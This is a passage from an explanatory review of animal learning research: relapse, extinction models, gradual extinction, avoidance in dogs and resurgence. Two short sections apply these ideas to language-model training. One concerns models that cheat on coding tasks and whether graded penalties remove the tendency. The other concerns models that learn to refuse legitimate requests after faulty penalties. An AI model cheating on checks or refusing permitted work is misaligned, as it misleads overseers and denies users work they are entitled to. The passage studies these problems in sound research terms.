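
### The brain during relapse

If punishment and extinction teach similar things, relapse after either should depend on similar parts of the brain. To test this, experimenters inject a drug that silences a small brain region during the relapse test, or blocks one of its chemical signals, and see whether the rat still presses.

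Marchant and colleagues find considerable overlap between the brain mechanisms of relapse after punishment and after extinction. Silencing the lateral hypothalamus reduced relapse to alcohol after both procedures, as did blocking one family of dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. Silencing the ventral subiculum, through which much of the hippocampus sends its output, reduced relapse to heroin after extinction and to alcohol after punishment. Much of this evidence comes from separate studies, sometimes with different drugs, so it is weaker than a direct comparison.

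Pelloux and colleagues did make a direct comparison, in rats with identical cocaine training. They silenced two parts of the amygdala, a region best known for its role in fear:

| Part silenced | Where they tested the rats | After extinction | After punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basolateral amygdala | Training chamber | Less cocaine-seeking | More |
| Basolateral amygdala | Chamber where pressing had stopped | No relapse | Relapse |
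| Central amygdala | Training chamber | Less cocaine-seeking | No change |
| Central amygdala | Chamber where pressing had stopped | No relapse | Relapse |

The results from the chamber where pressing had stopped are the most informative about suppression. With either part of the amygdala silenced, punished rats pressed for cocaine in the chamber where pressing had brought shocks, though they had not changed places or received cocaine again. Their motivation to seek the drug must have been present all along, with the amygdala helping to restrain it. The injection may simply have made them less afraid of the shock, but even then, fear had been suppressing a motivation that was still there. Marchant and colleagues do not know whether the result holds for drugs other than cocaine.

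The amygdala had a different role in extinguished rats, since silencing it reduced their relapse and did not make them press in the extinction chamber. The shell, the outer part of the nucleus accumbens, seems to help restrain drug-seeking in these rats. When experimenters silenced it, they began to seek alcohol or cocaine again in the extinction chamber. The shell can also promote drug-seeking, depending on the drug and on which chemical signal the experimenters block. But extinguished rats, like punished ones, were holding back a response that they could still make.

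## Gradual extinction and when old learning is revised

Rescorla's experiments with pellets and sugar water pose a problem for a simple rule that he and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 to describe how animals learn that one event signals another. The rule became one of the most influential ideas in the study of conditioning, and it implies that extinction undoes the original learning.

### A rule that predicts unlearning

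The rule is easiest to follow in fear conditioning. A rat hears a tone that ends with a foot shock, and after a few repetitions it freezes when the tone starts. The shock is not a punishment here, because it comes whatever the rat does. Extinction means playing the tone without the shock until the rat stops freezing. Fernando, Murray and Milton (2013), in *The amygdala*, give the rule in a form that, for a single signal, comes to this:

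ΔV = αβ(λ − V)

V is the strength of the link between tone and shock, and ΔV is the change in V on one trial. λ is the greatest strength the link can reach, which is zero on trials without a shock. α and β set the speed of learning. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the animal expects and what happens.

Suppose that αβ is 0.2 and that λ is 1 when the shock comes. The first pairing raises V from 0 to 0.2, the second to 0.36, and after twenty pairings it is 0.99. The first tone without shock then lowers V to 0.79, and after twenty such tones it is about 0.01. V changes only on trials with the tone, so it should stay at 0.01 if the rat then spends a month in its home cage, but real rats become afraid of the tone again.

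In Bouton's interference account, extinguished behavior returns because the animal stores extinction as separate learning. This raises the question of why the animal doesn't just correct the old learning, and whether it ever does.

### Sorting experience into situations

In a model that David Redish and colleagues proposed in 2007, the learner sorts its experience into "states". Each state has a typical observation, made up of the place, the signal, whether a reward or shock came, and how long ago the last one came. When a new observation is close enough to a stored one, the learner assigns it to that state and updates the state's value with an error-correcting rule much like Rescorla and Wagner's. Otherwise it creates a new state, which is more likely after a run of outcomes worse than expected. Extinction in another chamber therefore gets its own state, while the first state keeps its value.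 When the learner is put back in the first chamber, its observations match the first state and the response returns.

Gershman, Blei and Niv (2010), in *Context, Learning, and Extinction*, point out two problems with this model. First, animals that hear a tone many times before it signals a shock are slow to learn to fear it, but less slow if the shocks begin in a different place, as though they had started a new state. The model does not predict this, because in it only outcomes that fall short of prediction encourage new states, and an unexpected shock exceeds prediction. The second problem is renewal in a third place, where the animal should do nothing because a new state in the model starts with a value of zero.

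Their own model treats the problem as one of inference. The animal assumes that a hidden cause produces what happens on each trial, and it has to work out whether the cause is one it has met before. In a laboratory the hidden cause might be the phase of the experiment, which the rat never observes directly. Before the animal knows whether a shock will follow the tone, the probabilities are:

P(old cause) = N / (t + w)

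P(new cause) = w / (t + w)

Here t is the number of trials so far, N is the number that the animal has put down to the old cause, and w is the weight it gives to meeting something new. Common causes are therefore more likely to occur again. Each cause also has its own chance of producing a tone without a shock:

P(no shock, given the old cause) = (n + 1) / (N + 2)

where n is the number of its trials that had no shock. The added 1 and 2 come from a uniform prior, which means that the animal begins by treating every possible shock rate as equally likely. A new cause has no trials yet, so its chance of producing no shock is 1/2. Multiplying each cause's two probabilities and dividing by the total gives the chance that a new cause is at work.

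If a rat hears twenty tones, all followed by shock, and then a tone with no shock, the old cause scores 20/21 × 1/22 and a new cause scores 1/21 × 1/2 when the weight w is 1. The probability of a new cause is then about 0.35. If shocks had followed only ten of the twenty tones, the old cause would score 20/21 × 11/22, and the probability of a new cause would be only about 0.05. Gershman, Blei and Niv set w to 0.1 in most of their simulations, which lowers the two probabilities to about 0.05 and 0.005. A new cause is still much more likely after the abrupt change than when only half the tones were followed by shock.

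What the rat learns depends on which cause it attributes the tone to. If it attributes the tone to the old cause, the shock rate it expects from that cause drops slightly, from 0.95 to 0.91. If it infers a new cause, the old estimate stays at 0.95, and the rat can use it again when the old cause seems to have returned. A gradual change is therefore more likely than an abrupt one to revise the old estimate.

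A change of place also counts as evidence. With three possible chambers, as in the simulations, the same calculation gives these probabilities of a new cause after one tone without shock:

| Earlier tones | Same chamber | Different chamber |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 shocked | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| 10 of 20 shocked | 0.02 | 0.28 |

The figures for the same chamber are lower than 0.35 and 0.05 because a familiar place is itself a sign of the old cause.

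The model also fits some odd findings about very young rats. Rats that learn to fear a tone at 16 days old and go through extinction at 17 days show no renewal when they return to the place where they learned the fear. If extinction waits until they are 22 days old, they do. Rats with damage to the hippocampus before training also failed to show renewal in one experiment, though two earlier experiments with other kinds of damage found it intact. Gershman, Blei and Niv reproduced these failures by setting w to zero, so that the simulated animal could not infer a new cause and had to average everything together. They already knew the results they were explaining, so this is weaker support than a successful prediction. Their model also has no proper representation of time, and they leave spontaneous recovery to future work.

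### Thinning out the shocks

In *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013) tested the prediction that a gradual change should revise the old learning. They gave rats three tones that each ended with a shock. The next day, in the same box, the rats heard 24 more tones. The standard group got no shocks. The gradual group got shocks with tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so the shocks became rarer. A third group got five shocks in roughly the reverse pattern, with tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so the shocks came closer together. No group got shocks with the last nine tones.

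In one experiment, with fifteen or sixteen rats in each group, the experimenters waited thirty days and played the tone again. In the other, with eight to twelve, they gave two shocks without the tone the day after extinction and tested the rats a day later. The table shows the share of the tone that the rats spent frozen:

| Group | End of extinction | 30 days later | End of extinction | After two reminder shocks |
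|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24% | 28% | 13% | 54% |
| Gradual | 30% | 22% | 26% | 32% |
| Reversed | 27% | 34% | 23% | 56% |

Rats in the gradual group, which received five extra shocks with the tone, ended up less afraid of it than rats in the standard group, which received none. The number of shocks cannot explain this, because the reversed group received just as many without the same benefit. The difference was far larger after the reminder shocks than after the thirty-day wait. The standard group recovered only four percentage points over those thirty days, so there was little spontaneous recovery to prevent. After the reminder shocks, the gradual group also froze less before the tone started, so some of its advantage was lower fear of the box.

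Gradual extinction was also slower to work. The day after extinction, the gradual and reversed groups were more afraid of the tone than the standard group. In a 2021 corrigendum, the experimenters removed one rat included by mistake and reported that the overnight rise in fear in those two groups was significant after all. The thirty-day result still held.

The hidden-cause model has difficulty explaining the reversed group's results. Its equations contain only the number of tones with and without shock, so the model predicts that the order of the shocks should not matter much, but it did. Gershman and colleagues accept that a successful account must include how the rate of shocks changes over time.

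### Weakening the shocks in steps

In *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain* (2024), Kennedy, Lee and colleagues made the shocks weaker instead of less frequent. Rats first learned to fear a tone paired with a 0.8-milliampere shock. Over the next three days, the gradual group heard the tone with shocks of 0.4, then 0.2, then 0.1 milliamperes, while the standard group heard the tone alone. Both groups then heard the tone alone for at least one more day and were tested two or three weeks later.

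Across six pooled experiments, the 46 rats given gradual extinction showed clearly less spontaneous recovery than the 47 given standard extinction, although both groups had frozen about equally at the end of extinction. The individual experiments, with about eight rats per group, were less consistent. In two of them, the groups differed significantly after a reminder shock but not after the delay, and in another they differed significantly after the delay but not after the shock.

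Two control groups showed that exposure to weak shocks was not enough to keep fear from returning and that the reduction had to be gradual. One received the same weak shocks in a scrambled order, and after a reminder shock it was as afraid as the standard group. The other went straight from 0.8 to 0.1 milliamperes, and after three weeks its fear had returned as much as the standard group's.

The benefit of gradual extinction also depended on place and timing. When rats learned the fear in one box and went through extinction in another, the gradual group showed more fear at the later test than the standard group. The same happened when extinction began three weeks after the original learning rather than one day. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that the change of place or time, combined with the weaker shock, made the rats start a new state. The weak shocks would then have taught them that the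 tone brings shock in that state too. This fits the calculation above, where a change of chamber makes a new cause much more likely even after a mixed history of shocks.

Other experiments have had mixed results. In rabbits that had learned to close a protective eyelid before an unpleasant stimulus, Kehoe and White weakened the stimulus gradually and still found spontaneous recovery. Gershman and colleagues suggest that even this gradual reduction might have felt abrupt to the rabbits, which is possible, but they proposed that explanation after the result was known. In *Gradual extinction reduces reinstatement*, Shiban, Wittmann and colleagues (2015) taught 31 people to expect blasts of air from a spider or a scorpion in virtual reality. They found that fear returned less when the blasts were gradually made less frequent. *The effect of gradual extinction training on the renewal* of conditioned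 skin responses (2024) reports an attempt to test renewal and relearning in people, but the gradual group was still reacting to the signal at the end of extinction, so the experimenters could not tell whether the response had returned.

Even the successful experiments do not establish that the rats permanently lost their fear of the tone. Gershman and colleagues and Kennedy and colleagues tested for spontaneous recovery and reinstatement, but not for renewal in the place of original learning or for rapid relearning. They also disagree about what gradual extinction does. Gershman and colleagues think it weakens the original memory. Kennedy and colleagues call it updating, but they also describe it as better interference, in which the original fear memory remains but the newer experience, stored in the same state, makes it harder to recall.

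### Extinction after a reminder

In 2009 Monfils and colleagues tried a different way to change the old memory, called *retrieval-extinction*. They gave rats a single reminder of the tone, followed soon afterwards by ordinary extinction. The idea is that recalling a memory makes it unstable for a few hours, until the brain stores it again, and that extinction during this period can alter the memory itself. *Neurochemical and molecular mechanisms underlying the retrieval-extinction effect* reports that the rats' fear stayed low in tests of spontaneous recovery, renewal and reinstatement. This is a stronger result than gradual extinction has produced, because it covers three ways in which fear returns.

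Other laboratories have had trouble repeating this result. *Emotional modulation of synapses, circuits and memory* describes later work in which Monfils's laboratory and a collaborating one looked for the reason. The reminder prevented spontaneous recovery in rats that differed in how readily they turned towards a signal, so this difference did not explain why some laboratories saw no lasting benefit. In the first experiment of *The role of prediction error and memory destabilization in extinction of cued-fear* (2018), the expected benefit did not appear.

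The evidence in people is weaker. An early study found that a single reminder ten minutes before extinction reduced the return of fear, as measured by sweating. According to *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* (2026), only a minority of later studies have replicated this. In one study of 244 people, fear returned whether or not they had received the reminder. *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales* (2025) reports that people lost their fear shortly after retrieval-extinction, but this is little evidence for the disputed claim that the loss lasts.

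Erasure may therefore be possible under some conditions, but nobody has found a procedure that achieves it reliably. The distinction between revising old learning and adding new learning may also be less sharp than it is in the models. *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* argues that even ordinary extinction probably does some of both. Extinguished responses usually return only in part, and extinction changes the connections between brain cells in ways that look like a weakening of the original memory. The partial return is weak evidence because a test may not recreate the conditions of the original learning, but the evidence from the brain changes is stronger.

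### Gradual penalties for neural networks

None of these experiments involved neural networks, so they don't show whether a penalty that grows in small steps would change a model's tendency to cheat more thoroughly than a full penalty from the start. Ordinary network training is closer to Rescorla and Wagner's rule than to the hidden-cause model, because the algorithm adjusts one set of weights and has no step that detects a new situation and sets the old learning aside. Both schedules might therefore overwrite the tendency. However, a network can learn to respond differently to different-looking inputs, which could protect an old tendency much as a second state does in the hidden-cause model.

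An experiment like Kennedy and colleagues' could test this. The experimenter would start with three identical copies of a model that cheats, then give one the full penalty at once, another a penalty that rises in steps, and the third the same range of penalties in scrambled order. Once all three had stopped cheating, the experimenter would reward cheating again and count how many training steps each copy needed to resume.

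## Dogs that kept avoiding a shock that no longer came

Rats gradually stop freezing at a tone that no longer brings a shock, but an animal that has learned a response to prevent the shock may never stop making it. Psychologists use the term "avoidance" for a response that prevents an expected unpleasant event. In the best-known example, dogs kept jumping over a barrier long after the experimenters had switched off the shock.

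### The two-sided box

Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne published the experiments in 1953. Their box had two compartments with a barrier and a gate between them. At the start of each trial, the light above the dog went out and the gate opened. Ten seconds later the floor on the dog's side gave a very strong shock, which lasted until the dog jumped to the other side. A dog that jumped within the ten seconds got no shock. On the next trial, the dog had to jump back.

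Solomon's *Punishment* (1964) reports that many dogs in such boxes were avoiding the shock reliably after only 5 to 15 training trials. By contrast, thirty dogs that had to lift a forepaw to avoid a shock needed about 200 to 600. Solomon thought paw-lifting was hard to learn because a shock makes a dog lift its paw by reflex, and reflexes make poor avoidance responses. The responses animals learned fastest also lasted longest.

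The experimenters then switched off the shock. The dogs were still jumping after 200 trials without it, and they jumped sooner after the signal than they had at first.

Not all avoidance lasts like this. Wyrwicka (1980), in *Mechanisms of Motivation in Avoidance Behavior*, notes that avoidance fades after a few trials if the shock was weak and came long after the signal. It can last for months if the shock was strong and came within a few seconds of the signal.

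Solomon and his colleagues also tried punishing the jumps by putting the shock in the compartment the dog was jumping into, so a dog that stayed where it was would have been safe. Many dogs jumped faster, and some yelped before they landed. Solomon later concluded that punishing a response with the same kind of shock that originally taught it tends to strengthen it at first. After several shocks the response may weaken, but not always.

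Carlsmith trained some rats to run from a shock and others to run from a loud horn, then punished the running with either the shock or the horn. The rats stopped running sooner when the punishment was different from what they had learned to run from. Punishing them with the same thing probably revived the fear that had made them run.

Finally, the experimenters put a sheet of glass in the dogs' way. According to Wyrwicka, the dogs stopped trying to jump when the glass was there but still jumped when it was not.

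### Fear first, then relief

Early psychologists treated avoidance as a reflex like the salivation of Pavlov's dogs. *Avoidance learning*, a review of the theories, describes how Bekhterev's dogs learned to lift a leg at a signal for shock. But an avoiding dog prevents the shock, whereas salivating doesn't affect whether a dog gets its food. If avoidance is instead a rewarded response, the reward must be the absence of a shock. Shocks are absent most of the time, and according to *Safety out of control*, early learning theorists struggled to explain how the absence of an event could be rewarding.

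Hobart Mowrer proposed an answer in 1947 that became known as two-factor theory. The first factor is fear. The dog learns that the dark compartment and open gate precede a shock, so it comes to fear them. The second factor is relief. Jumping takes the dog away from the frightening signal, and the drop in fear rewards the jump. Because that drop is an actual event, the dog doesn't need to notice that a shock is missing.

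Some evidence supports this. Mowrer and Lamoreaux found that animals learned avoidance more easily when the response both ended the signal and prevented the shock. Soltysik and Kowalska found that a sound paired with shock raised an animal's heart rate, which fell again once the animal made its avoidance response and the sound stopped.

Two-factor theory predicts that Solomon's dogs should have stopped jumping. Each trial without a shock should have made the signal less frightening, so each jump should have brought less relief until the dog had no reason to jump. Solomon and Wynne argued in 1954 that a dog that jumps at once does not give its fear time to develop, so the fear cannot fade. They called this the conservation of anxiety. They also proposed that fear learning is partly irreversible, citing some dogs whose heart reactions to a shock signal had lasted for years.

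Their reply creates a difficulty, because a dog that isn't afraid when it jumps gets no relief from jumping. Fear also seems to decline with practice. In 1963 Kamin, Brimer and Black measured rats' fear of a signal by how much it interrupted their pressing a lever for food. Rats that had avoided the shock 27 times in a row feared the signal less than rats that had avoided it nine times in a row. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary*, from a textbook on learning, gives the defenders' answer, which is to treat fear as an inner state or an expectation instead of a visible reaction. This rescues the theory but makes it harder to test.

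Campese, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Pavlovian Extinction and Recovery Effects in Aversive Pavlovian to Instrumental Transfer*, tested how reducing fear of a signal affects avoidance. They taught rats that a tone ended with a shock. In another box, the same rats got a shock without warning every five seconds unless they ran to the other side, and each crossing prevented shocks for thirty seconds. When the experimenters later played the tone in this box, one group crossed about 4.4 times a minute. A second group, which had heard the tone 25 times without a shock the day before, crossed only about 2.8 times a minute. Before the tone started, both groups crossed about equally often.

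Extinction had therefore reduced the extra avoidance that the tone caused, but not the ordinary avoidance. This does not refute Mowrer, because the rats may still have feared the box itself, where the extinction had not taken place.

### Fewer shocks, or an expectation of none

In 1966 Herrnstein and Hineline gave rats shocks at irregular times with no warning signal. Pressing a lever made the shocks less frequent for a while but did not stop them, and the rats learned to press. Herrnstein and Hineline concluded that fewer shocks are enough of a reward, and that a theory of avoidance does not need fear. Defenders of two-factor theory replied that the passing of time can become a frightening signal, but this explanation works less well when the shocks come irregularly. Hineline later found that rats will press to delay a shock even if they end up with just as many, which counts against the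 simple versions of both theories.

The idea that fewer shocks are the reward for jumping can explain why the dogs persisted. A dog that always jumps gets no shocks before or after the experimenter disconnects the apparatus, so it has no evidence that anything has changed.

Seligman and Johnston's 1973 theory explains this through the dog's expectations. The trained dog expects no shock if it jumps and a shock if it stays, and it prefers no shock. Every jump confirms the first expectation, but the dog never stays to test the second. It can therefore go on jumping calmly, as a person might go on locking the door on a street that no longer has burglars. Fear gets the dog moving early in training, but it does not have to last.

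This account explains more than two-factor theory does, but it treats the dog as weighing up two outcomes and doesn't specify how much each trial should change its behaviour. Reinforcement learning offers a model that specifies the size of that change.

### The actor and the critic

In 2010 Tiago Maia applied the actor-critic model, a standard design in reinforcement learning, to avoidance. *Absence of “Warm-Up” during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* describes the model's two parts. The critic learns how good or bad each situation is, and the actor uses the critic's predictions to learn which response to choose. The critic corresponds roughly to fear learning in Mowrer's theory, and the actor to learning through relief.

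Both parts learn from the same prediction error:

δ = r + V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward or shock received, V(now) is the value of the present situation and V(next) is the value of the next one. Suppose early shocks have given the warning a value of −0.8 and the other side of the box is safe, with a value of 0. A dog that jumps in time gets neither food nor shock, so r is 0 and the prediction error is 0 + 0 − (−0.8) = +0.8. The outcome is better than the critic predicted, so the actor becomes more likely to jump, even though the dog received no reward.

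The same error also makes the critic's value for the warning less negative. In the table below, each update adds a fifth of the error to that value and the whole error to the actor's preference for jumping, p. This preference starts at 0, and the preference for staying remains at 0. The chance of jumping is 1 / (1 + e^−p), so it starts at 50%.

| Jump | Value of the warning | Prediction error | Preference after the jump | Chance of jumping next time |
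|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | −0.80 | +0.80 | 0.80 | 69% |
| 2nd | −0.64 | +0.64 | 1.44 | 81% |
| 5th | −0.33 | +0.33 | 2.69 | 94% |
| 10th | −0.11 | +0.11 | 3.57 | 97% |
| 20th | −0.01 | +0.01 | 3.95 | 98% |

By the twentieth jump, the critic assigns almost no negative value to the warning, yet the actor is more likely to jump than ever. The outcome of jumping now matches the prediction, so the error is 0 and the preference for jumping doesn't change. Mowrer's theory requires continued relief to maintain jumping, whereas in the actor-critic model relief builds up a preference that remains after the relief ends.

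The same equation gives the opposite result for food. If a rat expects 0.8 from pressing a lever and the pellets stop, the error is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8, and the preference for pressing falls. Withholding the shock from an animal that has already avoided it causes no such change.

The model also explains why weak shocks produce less persistent avoidance. If the warning's value starts at only −0.2, the errors add up to 1 in the long run, and the chance of jumping levels off at about 73%. The dog then stays more than a quarter of the time, which gives it many chances to learn that staying is safe. If the effort of each jump also counted as a small penalty, staying would turn out slightly better than predicted, and the preference for jumping would very slowly weaken.

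The model is less accurate for punished jumps. Once the warning's value is back at 0, a shock worth −1 on landing gives an error of −1, which should weaken jumping immediately. Many of Solomon's dogs jumped faster instead. In a fuller model, a shock on one side of the box would have to make the dog more afraid of the other side, as Carlsmith's results with rats suggest it does.

### What the dog learns behind the glass

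The glass keeps the dog there until the moment when the shock used to come. In Seligman and Johnston's terms, the dog finally tests its second expectation, that staying leads to a shock, and no shock comes.

The simple actor-critic model has trouble here because, if the warning's value has already returned to 0, a safe trial behind the glass gives an error of 0 and leaves the actor unchanged. The model works better if each second of the warning has its own value. A dog that jumps after two seconds never reaches the tenth, so the tenth second keeps its value of −0.8 while the first two return to 0.

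When the glass blocks a jump, the dog moves from a harmless moment towards one it dreads. This produces a negative prediction error, which weakens the actor's tendency to jump. When the tenth second passes without a shock, the error is positive and strengthens the tendency to stay. After enough of these trials, the dread is gone and the dog's preference for jumping over staying is weaker.

Baum found in 1966 that rats quickly stopped avoiding after he had kept them for a few minutes, without shocks, on the floor where they had earlier been shocked. But Wyrwicka cites a later study by Prado-Alcalá in which this method sometimes worked only when combined with brain stimulation that produced a competing behaviour.

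Bregadze and Fonberg each found a way to stop avoidance without a barrier. In Fonberg's method, the signal continued after the dog's avoidance response and ended only when the dog had not responded for ten seconds. The dogs stopped avoiding completely after four sessions totaling 46 trials. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that their fear learning was irreversible. It fits both Mowrer's theory and the actor-critic model, since the dogs now got relief by withholding the response rather than making it.

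The dogs that stopped jumping when the glass was in place, then jumped again once it was gone, may have learned that staying was safe only when the glass was there. This resembles renewal, with the glass as part of the context. If so, forcing an animal to test its expectation in one situation may not change what it does in another.

### Why punished rats start again

Skinner's slapped rats soon went back to pressing the lever, but Solomon's dogs kept jumping. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues list the same contrast in a table of types of aversive learning, with rapid extinction after punishment and slow extinction after avoidance. This seems odd at first, because a punished rat also prevents a shock by leaving the lever alone.

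A rat punished for pressing a lever has more to gain by risking a shock than a dog that has learned to avoid one. The rat still has a reason to press, because it is hungry and the lever has produced food. Sooner or later it tries again and finds that the shocks have stopped. The dog has no reason to stay on the side where the shock used to come. Jumping takes little effort and has always worked, and as long as the dog keeps jumping, it can't find out that the shocks have stopped.

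Several theorists have treated punishment as a kind of avoidance. On Mowrer's account, the punished rat's own movements towards the lever act as the warning signal, and doing something else brings relief. Solomon agreed and used the idea to explain why the effects of punishment sometimes last. He pointed out that in most experiments where the effects wore off, the animal had no other way to get its reward, so it had to risk a shock or go hungry. When Whiting and Mowrer punished rats for taking one route to food and then gave them another, the rats never went back to the first.

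In preliminary observations, researchers in Solomon's laboratory also swatted puppies with a newspaper for eating horsemeat and rewarded them for eating pellets. The puppies ate pellets eagerly, but starved to death if they had only horsemeat. Mild punishment can therefore have extreme effects, even on a hungry animal, if the animal has learned a clear rule about what is allowed.

Solomon proposed an experiment to make the effects of punishment last longer. Instead of a brief jolt, the rat would get a shock that continued until it huddled in a corner. To press the lever again, it would have to lose both its fear of the lever and its habit of huddling. Solomon had no results to report, but the idea follows naturally from what the dogs did.

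### Models that avoid too much

A penalty can trap an artificial learner in the same way. Suppose a language model works on programming tasks and a detector treats every change to a test file as cheating. Some users ask the model to repair a faulty test, which is a legitimate request. The detector penalises those repairs too, so the model learns to refuse them. The developers notice the mistake, correct the detector and continue training.

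The corrected detector helps only if the model tries a repair. If it does so in one of every 10,000 answers on average, and 5,000 such requests remain in training, there is about a 61% chance that it never tries. Its refusals all earn the same low reward, so the baseline settles at that reward and the advantage is 0. As with the dogs, the outcome matches the expected one, so nothing pushes the behavior to change.

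Language models sometimes refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a program. The dog experiments cannot show that models refuse because they don't try answering. A model might also refuse because it confuses the two kinds of request, or because its training contained few harmless ones. If a lack of trying is the cause, refusals should persist through further training in which a proper answer would earn full reward, then drop quickly once the developers make the model answer a few times.

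Developers can keep a model from refusing more easily than Solomon could keep the dogs from jumping with his glass barrier. They can write the first words of a helpful reply for the model and reward what follows, or fine-tune it on complete examples of good answers. They would also need to test it on requests worded differently from those examples, in case it has learned that answering is safe only under the training conditions, as the dogs learned that staying put was safe only while the glass was there.

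The trap also matters when the detector is right. A penalty changes the network only when the model misbehaves and the detector catches it. Once the model stops trying to cheat, it receives no more penalties, so they no longer act on whatever produced the cheating, even if some of it remains.

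## Old behaviour that returns when its replacement stops being rewarded

Whiting and Mowrer's rats never went back to the route where they had met a shock, but their new route went on leading to food. Trainers often stop an unwanted behaviour by rewarding another in its place, and they seldom keep up the reward for ever. Psychologists study what happens when it ends with an experiment in three phases:

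1. Response 1 earns food.
2. Response 1 earns nothing, and response 2 earns food.
3. Neither response earns anything.

If response 1 becomes more frequent again in phase 3, it has resurged. Neither a change of place nor relearning can explain the increase, because the animal stays in the same place throughout and response 1 still earns nothing.

### Rats, pigeons and a key that never paid

In 1970 Leitenberg, Rawson and Bath stopped giving rats food for pressing one lever and fed them for pressing a second one instead. The rats gave up the first lever more quickly than they would have under extinction alone. When the second lever stopped producing food too, they partly went back to the first.

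In *On the Rediscovery of the Principle of Resurgence* (2015), Robert Epstein recalls coming across the same effect by accident while working with Skinner. Two pigeons had learned to peck at a moving spot of light that came just before food. The experimenters then presented the light and the food at unrelated times, and after about a dozen sessions the pecking had fallen from more than 150 pecks a minute to about 15 in one bird and 5 in the other. Epstein disconnected the feeder to eliminate the remaining pecking. About ten minutes later the birds began to peck rapidly again, and neither he nor Skinner could explain why.

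He later proposed that food delivered regardless of what a bird does still follows some movement, such as a turn or a step, and so rewards it. In his view, these unknown movements had replaced pecking, and the ten-minute pause occurred because the birds had to give them up after the food stopped before pecking could return.

He tested this in 1983 with a replacement behaviour he could observe. Six pigeons earned food by pecking one of two keys, and then pecking stopped producing food for one to twelve sessions. Next he rewarded each bird twenty times for something incompatible with pecking, such as raising its wings, and then stopped all the food. All six started pecking the old key again between 21 and 195 seconds after the last reward. One bird pecked the other key, which had never produced food, once in ten minutes.

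This control matters because animals try many things when food stops, and a bird that was merely agitated would have pecked both keys. Epstein (1985), in *Extinction-Induced Resurgence*, describes an even clearer case. A pigeon earned food by pecking the right-hand key of three, and then by pecking the centre key, until it no longer pecked the right key at all. When Epstein stopped the food, the bird kept pecking the centre key and did not touch the right one for forty minutes. As its pecking at the centre slowed, it turned to the right key and pecked it nearly 900 times in twenty minutes. It pecked the left key, which had never produced food, seven times in the whole hour. Three other birds gave similar results.

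The evidence in people is less clear. Sweeney and Shahan (2015), in *Resurgence of target responding does not exceed increases in inactive responding*, gave volunteers an option that was never rewarded, alongside the old option and its replacement. When the replacement stopped being rewarded, the volunteers' choices of the old option increased no more than their choices of the never-rewarded one. They may just have been looking for anything that worked.

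Podlesnik, Ritchey and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Systematic Review of Procedures and Analyses*, also count it as resurgence when the old response returns because experimenters punish the replacement.

### Resurgence as a choice

Timothy Shahan's laboratory first explained resurgence with behavioural momentum theory, which compares a response to a moving object that is hard to stop. According to *Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory*, the rate of reward corresponds to the object's mass and the rate of responding to its velocity. Utah State University's *Timothy Shahan Lab* cites a number of shortcomings in that theory as the reason for a new one, which Shahan and Andrew Craig published in 2017 as *Resurgence as Choice*. In the new theory, the animal divides its effort between the options according to what it remembers of their rewards:

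share of response 1 = V1 / (V1 + V2 + 1/A)

V1 and V2 are the remembered values of the two responses, and A is the arousal that reward produces. When arousal is high, 1/A is small and the animal spends most of its effort on the two responses, but as arousal falls it spends more time on other activities, such as grooming.

Suppose that V1 has fallen to 0.1 after extinction, that V2 is 0.9 because the replacement is well rewarded, and that 1/A is 0.2. The old response then gets 0.1/1.2, or about 0.08, of the animal's effort. If the replacement stops being rewarded and V2 falls to 0.1, the old response's share triples to 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, although V1 has not changed. The old response had been rare mainly because the replacement was better rewarded.

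The example keeps arousal (A) constant, but an animal that loses its rewards should also become less aroused. If A fell to a fifth of its earlier level, 1/A would rise from 0.2 to 1 and the share would be 0.08 again. So in this example the old response returns only if 1/A rises by less than the 0.8 that V2 lost.

### Old rewards and their age

Shahan and Craig needed a way to calculate V1 and V2 from the animal's history. They adapted the temporal weighting rule, which Devenport and Devenport had proposed for animals that look for food in several places. The rule weights each past experience by one divided by its age, and then scales the weights so that they add up to 1:

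weight = (1/age) / (sum of 1/age over all experiences)

Suppose a rat had one training session 11 days ago, when pressing was rewarded, and one extinction session 1 day ago, when it was not. The training memory gets a weight of (1/11) / (1/11 + 1/1), or 0.08. If a rewarded session counts as 1 and an unrewarded one as 0, the remembered value of pressing is also 0.08. Thirty days later the two memories are 41 and 31 days old, and the weight of the training memory is (1/41) / (1/41 + 1/31), or 0.43. The rat's memories have not changed, but the extinction is no longer much more recent than the training, and this produces spontaneous recovery.

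The same rule explains why V2 falls much faster than V1 in phase 3. Suppose that response 1 produced food for ten sessions and response 2 for the next ten. If the latest session counts as age 1, V1 is then 0.19 and V2 is 0.81. One more session without food lowers V2 to 0.55 but V1 only to 0.17, because the newest experience has the largest weight.

Many other models use an exponential average, in which each new experience reduces the weight of all the older ones by the same proportion. If weights halve every day, a memory ten days older than another has about a thousandth of its weight, and the ratio will be the same a month later. Van Allsburg and Shahan (2024), in *How do animals weigh conflicting information about reward sources over time?*, point out that such an average therefore can't produce spontaneous recovery by itself, and note how common exponential averages are in reinforcement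 learning and artificial intelligence. A program that uses one could still show resurgence, because V2 can fall below V1 under either rule.

Animals seem to go back to older preferences after a delay. Van Allsburg and Shahan describe wild squirrels and chipmunks that found seeds at one feeding stand and later at another. When tested soon afterwards, the animals went only to the stand where they had most recently found seeds, but after a longer wait they divided their visits about equally between the two. None chose a third stand that had never held food, so they were not choosing at random.

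Most such studies had tested delays of no more than two days. Van Allsburg and Shahan gave rats two levers, of which A gave rewards about nine times as often as B, and then reversed the rates. After delays of up to 32 days, the rats' preference had shifted back towards A, but neither the exponential average nor the temporal weighting rule matched the size and pattern of the shift. Van Allsburg and Shahan (2025), in *Further examining how animals weigh conflicting information about reward sources over time*, therefore tested whether rats simply explore at random as time passes, which would also even out their preferences. The weighting rule's figure of 0.43 after a month is best read as an illustration of the mechanism, since the rule is more reliable for delays under 48 hours.

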